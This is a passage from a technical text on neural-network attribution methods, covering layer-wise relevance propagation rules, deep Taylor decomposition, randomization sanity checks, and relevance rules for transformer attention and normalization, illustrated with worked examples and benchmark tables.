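In the second row the contributions almost cancel, and only LRP-0 produces large numbers. Unlike LRP-ε, the other three rules limit the shares without losing any relevance.

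The last row shows a weakness of α2β1. The second input hardly matters, yet it receives −1, because the rule always divides the same total relevance among the negative contributions, however small they are. The rule also needs contributions of both signs. The inputs of $h_1$ contribute 2 and 1, so the formula doubles the relevance of $h_1$ and has no negative part to subtract.

The γ rule adapts to the size of the negative contributions, but its denominator can still be close to zero. If a ReLU is on and has no positive bias, its positive contributions outweigh its negative ones, and the positive contributions' total share stays below $(1 + \gamma)/\gamma$ times the unit's relevance. A positive bias removes this guarantee. Suppose the contributions are 1 and −1.99 and a bias of 2 keeps the unit on. With $\gamma = 1$ and the bias left out, the denominator is $2 - 1.99 = 0.01$, and the shares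 are 200 and −199 times the unit's relevance.

In the small network, the z+ attributions don't jump when $h_3$ switches on, as the LRP-0 attributions did. Between $(2, 1.99)$ and $(2, 2.01)$, they go from (4.00, 3.98) to (4.00, 4.06), a change of 0.08 that matches the change in the score.

These rules can assign positive relevance to an input that lowers the score. At $x = (1, 2)$, the score is 10. Raising $x_1$ slightly lowers the score, and setting $x_1$ to zero raises it to 12, so $x_1$ counts against the output by both measures. LRP-0 gives relevances of (−2, 12). The z+ rule gives (2, 8), because it includes the positive contribution of $x_1$ through $h_1$ but ignores its negative contribution through $h_3$. The γ rule with $\gamma = 1$ gives (0.67, 9.33), which still has the wrong sign for $x_1$.

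### Why the gradient doesn't come back

For LRP-0, the substitution $R_i = x_i\,g_i$ recovered the gradient's rule because the denominator cancelled against the unit's weighted sum. The same substitution in the z+ rule, for inputs that aren't negative, gives

$$g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}^+\,\frac{x_j}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}^+}\,g_j$$

The negative weights no longer appear, and the remaining fraction is the unit's value divided by the sum of its positive contributions. For $h_2$ this fraction is 1/4, so $x_1$ receives $2 \cdot \tfrac14 = 0.5$ times the signal, although the derivative of $h_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is 2.

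The two ways of writing a maximum with one ReLU have the same gradient at the same input, but z+ gave them different attributions, so no formula that uses only the gradient and the input can reproduce z+.

### Deriving z+ from a Taylor expansion

Since z+ doesn't follow from the gradient at the input, it needs another justification. Montavon and colleagues offered one called deep Taylor decomposition, which uses derivatives at a different point. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus the effect of each input's distance from that point:

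$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

If $\tilde x$ is a root, meaning that $f(\tilde x) = 0$, the terms of the sum divide the output among the inputs. Finding a good root of a whole network is slow and may fail, so Montavon and colleagues expand one unit at a time. For a ReLU unit with non-negative inputs and a bias that isn't positive, the derivation runs as follows:

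1. Treat the unit's relevance as a function of its inputs, $R = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z = \sum_i x_i w_i + b$. If the unit is off, there is nothing to divide.
2. If it is on, shrink all the inputs that have positive weights towards zero and leave the others alone. Once the shrinking inputs reach zero, only non-positive terms remain in $z$, so the unit must have switched off somewhere on the way.
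3. Find that point. The positive contributions add up to $P = \sum_k x_k w_k^+$, and $z$ reaches zero when each shrinking input has lost the fraction $z/P$ of its value. For these inputs, $x_i - \tilde x_i = x_i\,z/P$. For the others the difference is zero.
4. Multiply each difference by the derivative, which is $w_i$ while the unit is on. Since $z = R$, the share of input $i$ is $\dfrac{x_i w_i^+}{P}\,R$, which is the z+ rule.

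For $h_2$ at $(2, 1)$, only $x_1$ has a positive weight. The unit switches off when $x_1$ falls to 1.5, and this drop of 0.5, multiplied by the weight of 2, accounts for the unit's whole value of 1.

Other routes to a root lead to other rules:

| Route from (2, 1) | Root point | Shares | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both inputs towards zero | (0, 0) | (4, −3) | LRP-0 |
| Shrink only inputs with positive weights | (1.5, 1) | (1, 0) | z+ |
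| Go to the nearest root | (1.85, 1.23) | (0.31, 0.69) | w² |
| Go towards the worst inputs in the range 0 to 2 | (1.71, 1.14) | (0.57, 0.43) | zᴮ |

The zᴮ rule suits pixels, which have a minimum and a maximum value. Both the zᴮ and w² rules assign positive relevance to $x_2$, because they compare it with a higher value that would have switched the unit off.

Montavon and colleagues choose among the routes by where the root lies and by whether the shares add up to the output and are all nonnegative. Requiring nonnegative shares assumes that no pixel counts against the detected object. That is a strong assumption about a classifier, and $x_2$ violates it in $h_2$.

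In a deep network, the relevance of a hidden unit depends on the layers above as well as on its own value. In deep Taylor decomposition, Montavon and colleagues write this relevance as the unit's value times a factor that they treat as constant, although it also depends on the inputs. They tested the method on a network with one hidden layer, trained to output 100 if an image contained a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 otherwise. The summed relevances from an ordinary Taylor expansion differed from the network's output by 24.5 on average, while those from deep Taylor decomposition matched it. Training had kept all biases at or below zero, as the derivation requires. Large published classifiers have positive biases, which the researchers treated as extra units that can absorb relevance.

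*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) criticizes the method's root points. A first-order expansion needs a continuous derivative between the root and the input, so in a ReLU network both points must lie in the same linear region, a connected set of inputs with the same gradient. If the root lies in another region, the gradient there may be completely different, and there is no bound on the expansion's error.

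The small network shows how this can happen. At $x = (5, 1)$, $h_2$ is 7 and is the maximum, so its relevance under the max rule is 14. The derivation treats this relevance as $2h_2$ down to the root at $x_1 = 1.5$. But when $x_1$ falls below 4, $h_1$ exceeds $h_2$, and $h_2$ has no relevance. So the expansion describes a function that the network doesn't compute. The z+ rule may still produce useful maps, but the Taylor argument no longer explains what its numbers mean.

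### Excitation backpropagation

Zhang and colleagues derived the same rule from probability and called it excitation backpropagation. A unit's z+ shares are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of a random walk. The walk starts at the score and moves down one layer at a time, going to each input with probability proportional to its positive contribution. An input's relevance is the score times the probability that the walk ends there. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which develops a more general version of this idea, confirms that the two rules are identical.

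### Randomizing the network

Clean maps are useful only if they depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back toward the input, and comparing the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't explain the trained network's decision. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative backward signals, failed the test because its maps hardly changed.

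*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* concludes that guided backpropagation and deconvolution fail in this way because they partly reconstruct the input image, a process unrelated to the network's decision. This would explain why people find their maps easier to interpret than gradient maps, even though they respond less to the choice of class.

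Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the test to relevance rules. (They also found a bug in the original code that had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when the early layers changed, but the method failed in their own version too.) They used a six-layer network for small photographs and two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 validation images. Three experiments measured how much information from the upper layers reaches the map:

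- They explained the score of the correct class and then of a random class, and compared the maps using SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images.
- They randomized the weights from the last layer downwards and compared the maps in the same way.
- They left the weights alone, replaced the relevances at one layer with two different sets of random numbers, and sent both down to the input. The cosine similarity of the results is 1 if they point in the same direction.

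In the first experiment, one group of methods, including z+, produced nearly the same map whichever class they explained, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Randomizing the weights split the methods into the same two groups. In the third experiment, every modified rule except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 in some network. With z+, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The commonly used α2β1 also converged. On VGG-16, only large values such as $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ weakened the effect, and they made the maps noisy.

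As a result, VGG-16's z+ maps for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable for a photograph containing both animals.

### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues explain these results by writing the backward pass as a product of matrices, one per layer. Each column holds the shares that one unit passes to the units below. Under z+, all the entries are non-negative, and multiplying many such matrices tends to make the columns of the product proportional to one another. A matrix with proportional columns has rank one, so it turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

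Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 0.8 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.2 to the second, and the second passes on 0.3 and 0.7. One class might start with all its relevance on the first unit and another class with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.300, 0.700) |
| 5 | (0.613, 0.388) | (0.581, 0.419) |
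| 10 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.599, 0.401) |

The difference between the classes halves at every layer because each step takes a weighted average of the same two columns. Negative shares can prevent this. With columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), which each also add up to 1, the difference would double at every layer.

The theorem concerns an infinite product whose matrices approach a limit. It excludes limits with a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. Real networks are finite, so their products only come close to rank one, but simulations by Sixt and colleagues suggest that they do so exponentially fast. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where a unit sends relevance only to its neighbourhood. The shares of relevance still depend on the values in the forward pass, so the map changes with the image, but it loses the information about which class the user asked for.

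Results for DeepLIFT support the explanation. The version Sixt and colleagues tested keeps positive and negative contributions separate but lets each influence the other during the backward pass. It converged only when they removed this interaction.

Common remedies helped only partly. One uses LRP-0 in the final fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers. With this combination, the maps for VGG-16 responded to randomization, but mostly by becoming stronger or weaker in whole areas while the fine detail stayed the same. The problem remained on ResNet-50. Another remedy subtracts the map of all other classes, which makes the result depend more on the class but does not prevent the underlying convergence.

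Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem because most test images contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. They also acknowledge that such maps may be adequate for some tasks. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local features can indicate the disease, and the image contains little evidence for a competing class.

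### Objections to the randomization test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) agree that maps should change when the weights change, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Most of the group had helped to invent LRP. They started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and LRP score poorly under randomization. For the other test, the group took 1,000 ImageNet images, replaced the 30 regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies, and measured how far the classifier's output fell. In this test, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

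They give two reasons for the conflict, one of which is noise. The SSIM formula contains the covariance of the two maps, so two unrelated random patterns score near zero, which counts as a perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, and the test can't separate the effect of that noise from a response to the weights.

A partly randomized network still resembles the original. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so the grass should stay irrelevant. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units has values at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size, and random weights with a mean of zero connect both groups to the next layer. Binder and colleagues prove that the chance of the weak group making the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%. In ResNet-34,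 skip connections also carry values past the randomized weights. Randomizing one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so the LRP map should have stayed nearly the same, as it did.

Preprocessing can also matter. Binder and colleagues cite a note by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients failed the test when it used absolute values and passed when it kept the signs.

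These objections are convincing reasons not to rank methods by their SSIM after randomization. They don't apply to the other two experiments by Sixt and colleagues, which left the weights intact. Skip connections and strongly active units don't justify giving a cat and a dog the same map when the network computes different scores for them. The blurring test doesn't support z+ either, since at least one of the LRP variants it used assigned negative relevance, with a β that adapted to each unit and could reach 3.

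### Bounds from 2025

The 2025 paper by Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan examines how large the matrices can make the attributions. A bound on the gradient depends on the size of the weights in every layer. The αβ rule divides by sums of contributions, which removes the scale of the weights from the bound on its attributions. If the backward pass starts with a relevance of 1, z+ attributions stay between 0 and 1 in a network of any depth.

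When someone averages maps over many altered copies of an image, a narrower range of values guarantees faster convergence. For α2β1, however, the range used in this guarantee is so large that the guarantee is of almost no use. For $n$ layers, the range is $2^{n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1}$, or about 3.2 billion when $\beta = 1$ and $n = 16$.

Binder and colleagues propose that the independence from weight norms explains why LRP reacts so little to randomization. It may be part of the reason, but unlike the rank-one argument, a limit on the size of attributions doesn't imply that two classes receive the same map.

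The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports blurring-style tests on three ImageNet classifiers, with 1,000 images for each. The maps predicted the network's behaviour less well when β was too high or γ too low, as expected, since both settings produce large shares of opposite sign. For SwinV2-Tiny, the supplement shows $\gamma = 10$ as too low and $\gamma = 1000$ as appropriate. At $\gamma = 1000$, $h_2$ would pass on shares of about 1.001 and −0.001, which is practically the same as z+. A test that removes highly ranked regions can therefore favour a rule that barely distinguishes between classes, because a map can often do well just by locating the main object.

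### Attribution as a game

Deep Taylor decomposition derives the z+ rule but not the general αβ rule. *Playing the Network Backward*, published in May 2026, derives the general rule by describing backward passes as games. It builds on Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's result that a ReLU network's output equals the value of a two-player game. The players move a token from the score towards the inputs, and each tries to collect more than the other.

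In the first version, the Stopping Game, the player whose turn it is at a unit decides whether to stop or continue. A player who continues receives the unit's bias as a reward. The token then moves at random to one of the unit's inputs, with probabilities proportional to the absolute weights, and the turn passes to the opponent if the weight is negative. When the token reaches an input of the network, the player whose turn it is receives that input's value. The game multiplies all rewards after a move by the sum of the unit's absolute weights, which undoes the scaling from the probabilities.

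From $h_2$, the token moves to $x_1$ with probability 2/5 and to $x_2$ with probability 3/5, and the multiplier is 5. At $(2, 1)$, continuing is worth $5\left(\tfrac25 \cdot 2 - \tfrac35 \cdot 1\right) = 1$, which is the value of $h_2$. Stopping is worth 0, so an optimal player continues exactly when the weighted sum is positive, which reproduces the ReLU.

The gradient is the token's weighted visits on the first player's turns minus those on the opponent's. With the multiplier included, the token visits $x_1$ with weight $5 \cdot \tfrac25 = 2$ on the first player's turn and $x_2$ with weight $5 \cdot \tfrac35 = 3$ on the opponent's. This gives (2, −3), the derivatives of $h_2$. The theorem shows that this works for a whole ReLU network when both players follow equilibrium strategies, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

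The second version, the Routing Game, lets the players choose the route. At an active unit, the token enters the positive or the negative contributions with equal probability, and a player picks an input from that group. The payoffs are logarithms, and the player also receives a bonus for spreading the choice over several inputs. A temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. In equilibrium, the probability of choosing input $i$ is proportional to

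$$|c_{ij}|^{1/\tau}$$

At $\tau = 1$ these are the shares within each half of the αβ rule, and α and β weight the halves. The stabilizing constant ε becomes an option to leave the game, which is attractive only at units with small contributions.

Other temperatures give new rules, whose shares have the same form as the power shares for a maximum, with $p = 1/\tau$. The contributions of 2 and 1 to $h_1$ get shares of 0.67 and 0.33 at $\tau = 1$, and 0.85 and 0.15 at $\tau = 0.4$. At very high temperatures, both shares approach one half. The temperature changes only how the backward pass divides the values from the forward run, which stay fixed.

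The games describe the gradient and the αβ rule in one framework, where the same kind of token moves through the same network. This shared framework doesn't show that αβ attributions measure contributions correctly. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that a network's architecture doesn't determine a unique game.

### Randomizing the routes

The framework also offers a different randomization test, which compares the probabilities of all the token's routes rather than heatmaps. It uses the Hellinger distance, which one backward pass computes exactly. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

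For both games, the distance rose sharply when the first layer was random, then levelled off near its value for two fully random networks. By contrast, on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, the α2β1 heatmap after full randomization still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of the methods compared. Across images, the two measures were almost unrelated.

The backward calculation therefore does change when the weights do, but that information is lost before it reaches the pixels. This agrees with the rank-one argument, but it doesn't help someone who looks only at the heatmap. The distance is also limited because a route includes every step from the score down, so new weights at the top change almost all routes, even if they end at the same pixels.

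### Localization on three classifiers

The last experiment tested whether changing the game improves the maps. It used photographs from 50 ImageNet classes with exact outlines of the objects, 50 images for choosing each method's settings and 565 for the test. The adapted αβ rule could vary the temperature and could also avoid units whose values were sensitive to noise. The main measure, attribution localization, scores how well the attribution falls within the object's outline:

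| Classifier | Adapted αβ rule | Compared LRP rule |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.711 | 0.644 (LRP-γ) |
| VGG-16 | 0.685 | 0.613 (LRP-ε) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.719 | 0.711 (LRP-γ) |

On ViT-B/16, the unmodified α2β1 rule scored only 0.509 and the gradient 0.411, so most of the gain came from the adaptations. Temperature had a large effect around the chosen settings, with localization falling from 0.723 at $\tau = 0.3$ to 0.461 at $\tau = 1$. The adapted rule also outperformed the best competing method on a second collection of photographs without new tuning, scoring 0.459 against 0.413.

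A map that matches an object's outline locates the object, but the classifier may also have used the background. Higher temperatures spread relevance into the surroundings, and some of that may be evidence the network used. In a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels from images given to ViT-B/16, a version of LRP designed for transformers predicted the effect better than the adapted rule, scoring 6.43 against 7.48 (lower is better). Choosing the adapted rule's settings for this test instead of for localization improved its score only to 6.78. The sharper maps produced by the localization settings were also less stable. Under small changes to the image, the largest relative change in the map was 0.729, compared with 0.166 for plain α2β1.

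## Attention, products and normalization

In networks built from weighted sums, ReLUs and maxima, LRP-0 provably equals gradient × input, and both add up to the score. Transformers also multiply values together, divide them by their overall magnitude and exponentiate them. The outputs of these operations don't scale in proportion to their inputs, so gradient × input no longer adds up to the score, and relevance propagation needs new rules.

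### How attention and normalization work

A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each list, using weighted sums. To update one token, the layer averages the values $v_i$ of all the tokens it can draw on, weighted by how well their keys $k_i$ match the token's query $q$:

$$a_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_i p_i\,v_i$$

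The dot product $q \cdot k_i$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The length of each list is $d$. The softmax turns the matches $a_i$ into attention weights $p_i$, which are positive and add up to 1. The layer multiplies computed quantities twice, first query by key and then weight by value.

Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a fixed range. It subtracts the mean of a token's list and divides by the standard deviation:

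$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \delta}}$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. A common variant, RMSNorm, leaves out the mean and divides by the root mean square.

### Why the contributions no longer add up

Euler's theorem implies that if multiplying every input by $t$ multiplies the output by $t^k$, the gradient × input contributions add up to $k$ times the output.

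For a product of two inputs, $k$ is 2. With $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 4$, the output is 12 and the derivatives are 4 and 3. Each input receives a contribution of 12, so the total is 24.

For normalization without $\delta$, $k$ is 0, because doubling every input leaves the output unchanged. RMSNorm divides the inputs 7 and 1 by 5 and returns 1.4 and 0.2. If the score is the first output, its derivatives are 0.004 and −0.028. The contributions are 0.028 and −0.028, which add up to 0 although the score is 1.4.

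For the softmax, the gradient × input contributions don't add up to a constant multiple $k$ of the output. If both inputs are 0, both outputs are 0.5, but every contribution is 0. If the inputs are 2 and 0, the first output is 0.88, and the contributions to it add up to 0.21.

An attention layer combines these effects. Suppose a query of 1 meets two tokens with keys 2 and 0 and values 3 and 1, all single numbers. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 2.76. Gradient × input assigns 2.64 and 0.12 to the two values, which already accounts for the whole output. It also assigns 0.42 to the first key and 0.42 to the query, because both affect the weights, so the total is 3.60 rather than 2.76.

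Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the size of this excess. They rewrote gradient × input as a relevance rule,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{x_i}{y_j}\,R_j$$

and checked each part of a transformer for conservation separately. In an attention layer, the excess is twice the covariance between the matches and the values, computed with the attention weights and multiplied by the backward signal. It is positive in the example because the token with the better match also has the higher value. They state the result for inputs with a mean of zero, but the two terms in their proof are covariances without that assumption.

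The backward step through layer normalization keeps only the fraction $\delta / (\mathrm{Var}(x) + \delta)$ of the relevance that reaches it, where $\delta$ is the small constant added to the variance. With a variance of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth remains. Many transformers normalize again just before computing the scores, so in those models the contributions of the last hidden values add up to almost zero, whatever the score is. Skip connections can make the total nonzero again in earlier layers, but that total has no fixed relation to the score.

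### Holding the weights and denominators fixed

Ali and colleagues fixed both steps by treating part of the computation as constant during the backward pass, a method known as conservative propagation, or CP-LRP.

In an attention layer, holding the weights $p_i$ fixed leaves an ordinary weighted sum, $y = \sum_i p_i v_i$, and LRP-0 divides its relevance among the values. In the example, the values receive relevance of 2.64 and 0.12, and the keys and the query receive none. In layer normalization, holding the denominator fixed leaves only the subtraction of the mean and multiplication by a constant. With the denominator of RMSNorm fixed, the input of 7 receives the full score of 1.4, and the input of 1 receives none.

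A programmer can implement both rules by marking the attention weights and denominators as constants, with `detach` in PyTorch, and then running gradient × input as usual. This skips some derivative calculations, which reduces computation. On film-review sentences, an explanation took 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 0.017 seconds for ordinary gradient × input.

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on two trained transformers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. With the new rules, the summed relevances followed the output score closely, apart from small gaps, which they attributed to biases. The gradient × input sums for the digit model were almost anticorrelated with the score.

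They then tested the rankings on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. For text, they started with a sentence of placeholder tokens, inserted the real tokens from most to least relevant, and tracked the probability of the correct class. The area under this curve is higher if the ranking puts influential tokens first:

| Constants in the backward pass | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Hate speech | Molecules |
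|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (gradient × input) | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 |
| Normalization denominators | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalization rule. The attention rule alone made the ranking slightly worse on two of these datasets, but it helped a little when added to the normalization rule. The test depends only on the ranking of the tokens, so it doesn't measure whether the relevances have the right size.

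### Passing relevance through the softmax

With fixed attention weights, a relevance map can show which values the layer used, but not why it attended to them. If a word matters only because it directs attention to another word, it receives no credit for that. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore send relevance back through the weights as well. The procedure for one attention layer is as follows:

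1. Divide the relevance of $y$ among the products $p_i v_i$ in proportion to their size, as LRP-0 does for any sum.
2. Split the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value.
3. Pass the weights' share through the softmax. The match $a_i$ receives $a_i\big(R(p_i) - p_i \sum_j R(p_j)\big)$.
4. Divide the relevance of each match among the products of query and key entries, and again give each factor half.

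Applying the ordinary rule to both factors of a product would give each of them the full relevance and double the total, which is the error gradient × input makes. The equal split is the Shapley division with a baseline of zero, because a product stays at zero until its last factor joins:

| Rule for $3 \cdot 4 = 12$ | Share of the 3 | Share of the 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 12 | 12 | 24 |
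| First factor held fixed | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Equal split | 6 | 6 | 12 |

In the attention example, the three methods give the following contributions:

| Method | Values 3 and 1 | Keys 2 and 0 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.64, 0.12 | 0.42, 0 | 0.42 | 3.60 |
| Attention weights fixed | 2.64, 0.12 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2.76 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32, 0.06 | 0.10, 0 | 0.10 | 1.59 |

AttnLRP leaves 1.17 of the output of 2.76 unassigned. When every match is zero, the softmax still returns equal weights. Achtibat and colleagues compare this default to a bias, which absorbs part of the relevance. They count the relevance as preserved, as in LRP-0 when a bias keeps its own share.

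Earlier versions of LRP for transformers forced all the relevance through the softmax, with bad results. In the example, the second match is 0 but its weight isn't, so the match would receive some relevance and the next step would divide by 0. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on the language model LLaMa 2-7b, the relevances reached $10^{15}$, compared with −4 to 4 for AttnLRP. The slope rule failed on sigmoids because they, like the softmax, aren't 0 when their input is 0.

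The softmax rule has the weakness that its relevances depend on where zero lies on the scale of the matches, which is arbitrary, just as it was for pixel values. Adding 1 to both matches changes their relevances from 0.21 and 0 to 0.31 and −0.10, even though the weights and the output stay the same.

### How much the softmax rule helps

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on several large models. For the first three rows of the table below, they replaced tokens or pixels with zeros, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order. Each number in these rows is the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. For the last two rows, they gave the model a text and a question and checked how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer.

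| Test | Gradient × input | Attention weights fixed | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer ViT-B-16, photographs | 0.80 | 2.53 | 6.19 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The softmax rule accounts for only part of these gains. For photographs, AttnLRP also used the γ rule in many of its linear layers, with γ tuned to the model. When the method with fixed attention weights used the same γ rule, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, so the treatment of attention accounts for only the remaining 0.13 of AttnLRP's advantage.

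In the language models, about half of the gain came from products outside the attention layers. LLaMa's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, multiply two signals together, and Mixtral also multiplies the outputs of its sub-networks by softmax weights. For LLaMa on Wikipedia text, changing only the attention rules raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and also changing the rule for the feed-forward products raised it to 10.93. For Mixtral, the corresponding changes raised the accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 and then to 0.78, and changing the rule for the softmax weights raised it to 0.96. Flan-T5 has neither kind of product, and the two methods were nearly equal on it.

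The question test measures whether a map looks plausible. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the model relies only on the marked answer, which isn't quite true. The removal test measures the model's own behaviour, but text with tokens zeroed out is unlike anything in the training data.

### The rules as a modified gradient

The earlier change of variables, $R = x\,g$, also works for these rules, and it turns them into changes to individual derivatives:

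| Operation | Ordinary gradient | Attention weights fixed | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times value | full signal to both | full signal to the value only | half the signal to each |
| Softmax | derivative | blocked | derivative |
| Query times key | full signal to both | blocked | half the signal to each |
| Normalization | derivative | denominator constant | denominator constant |

AttnLRP therefore uses the ordinary derivative of the softmax. In the attention example, its contributions equal gradient × input divided by 2 for the values, which pass through one product, and by 4 for the keys and query, which pass through two.

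To halve the derivatives of a product $u$, a programmer can replace it with $\tfrac12 u + \tfrac12 [u]$ in one line of code, where the brackets mark a constant. For the factors 3 and 4, the value is still 12, but the derivatives fall from 4 and 3 to 2 and 1.5, and multiplying each by its input gives 6 for both factors. Treating part of an expression as constant also gives the slope rule for the curved activation functions in transformers. GELU, for example, computes $f(z)$ by multiplying $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. Holding this factor fixed leaves a derivative of $f(z)/z$. Wang and colleagues used a modified gradient of this kind to find influences between time series.

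Some methods called LRP make only some of these replacements, so two studies of LRP can test different backward passes. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied the relevance rules only inside the attention blocks and not to the activation functions of the feed-forward layers.

### Locating components by patching

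A backward pass assigns a signal to hidden units as well as inputs, so it can also help find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. Achtibat and colleagues used relevance to do this in the language model Phi-1.5, which completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant units responded to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a unit associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the two units affect the model's output, but it is a single example.

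Activation patching tests components more systematically. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its activation from a second prompt, and record the change in the output. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes with two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between each component's two activations by the gradient.

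Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient in this product with the backward signal of LRP:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\big) \cdot g_{\text{LRP}}$$

Here $n$ is the component's activation. They used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a drink to A", with names in place of the letters. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two people, and the output is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. The table shows how well each method's estimates correlate with the results of activation patching, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

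| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The residual stream is the running total that the skip connections carry through the model. Across eight models, RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, and the exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. Its correlations were much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test.

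Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention in RelP. They held the normalization denominators fixed and used the slope rule for activation functions, with the equal split for products in the feed-forward layers of Qwen2 and Gemma2. The results therefore support these replacements but don't favour either treatment of the attention weights. A plausible reason for the improvement is that a patch is a large change, while the gradient describes small ones. But the slope rule averages the derivative between zero and the present value, not between the two prompts, so a better estimate isn't guaranteed. The correlation also ignores scale, so a method that doubled every estimated effect would score just as well.

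A second experiment looked for the features that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to match verbs to their subjects. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues selected features using 300 sentences, then used 100 others to measure how much of the model's performance remained when only those features were active. RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps and required less computation. Around 100 features accounted for most of the performance. Both experiments used short templates with a known contrast, so it is still unclear how well the method works on free text.

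### Removing one token at a time

Leave-one-out measures a token's importance by removing it and recording how much the output falls. In the attention example, removing the first token leaves only the value 1, so the output falls by 1.76. Removing the second token leaves only the value 3, so the output rises by 0.24. Both relevance methods give the second token a small positive contribution. They do not capture the rise because it comes from the increase in the other token's attention weight when the second token is removed.

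*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares the methods on BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The tests masked out one token at a time and correlated the changes with each method's attributions. They also included the removal test, which deletes tokens cumulatively in both orders and measures the difference between the curves:

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Same, IMDB |
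|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

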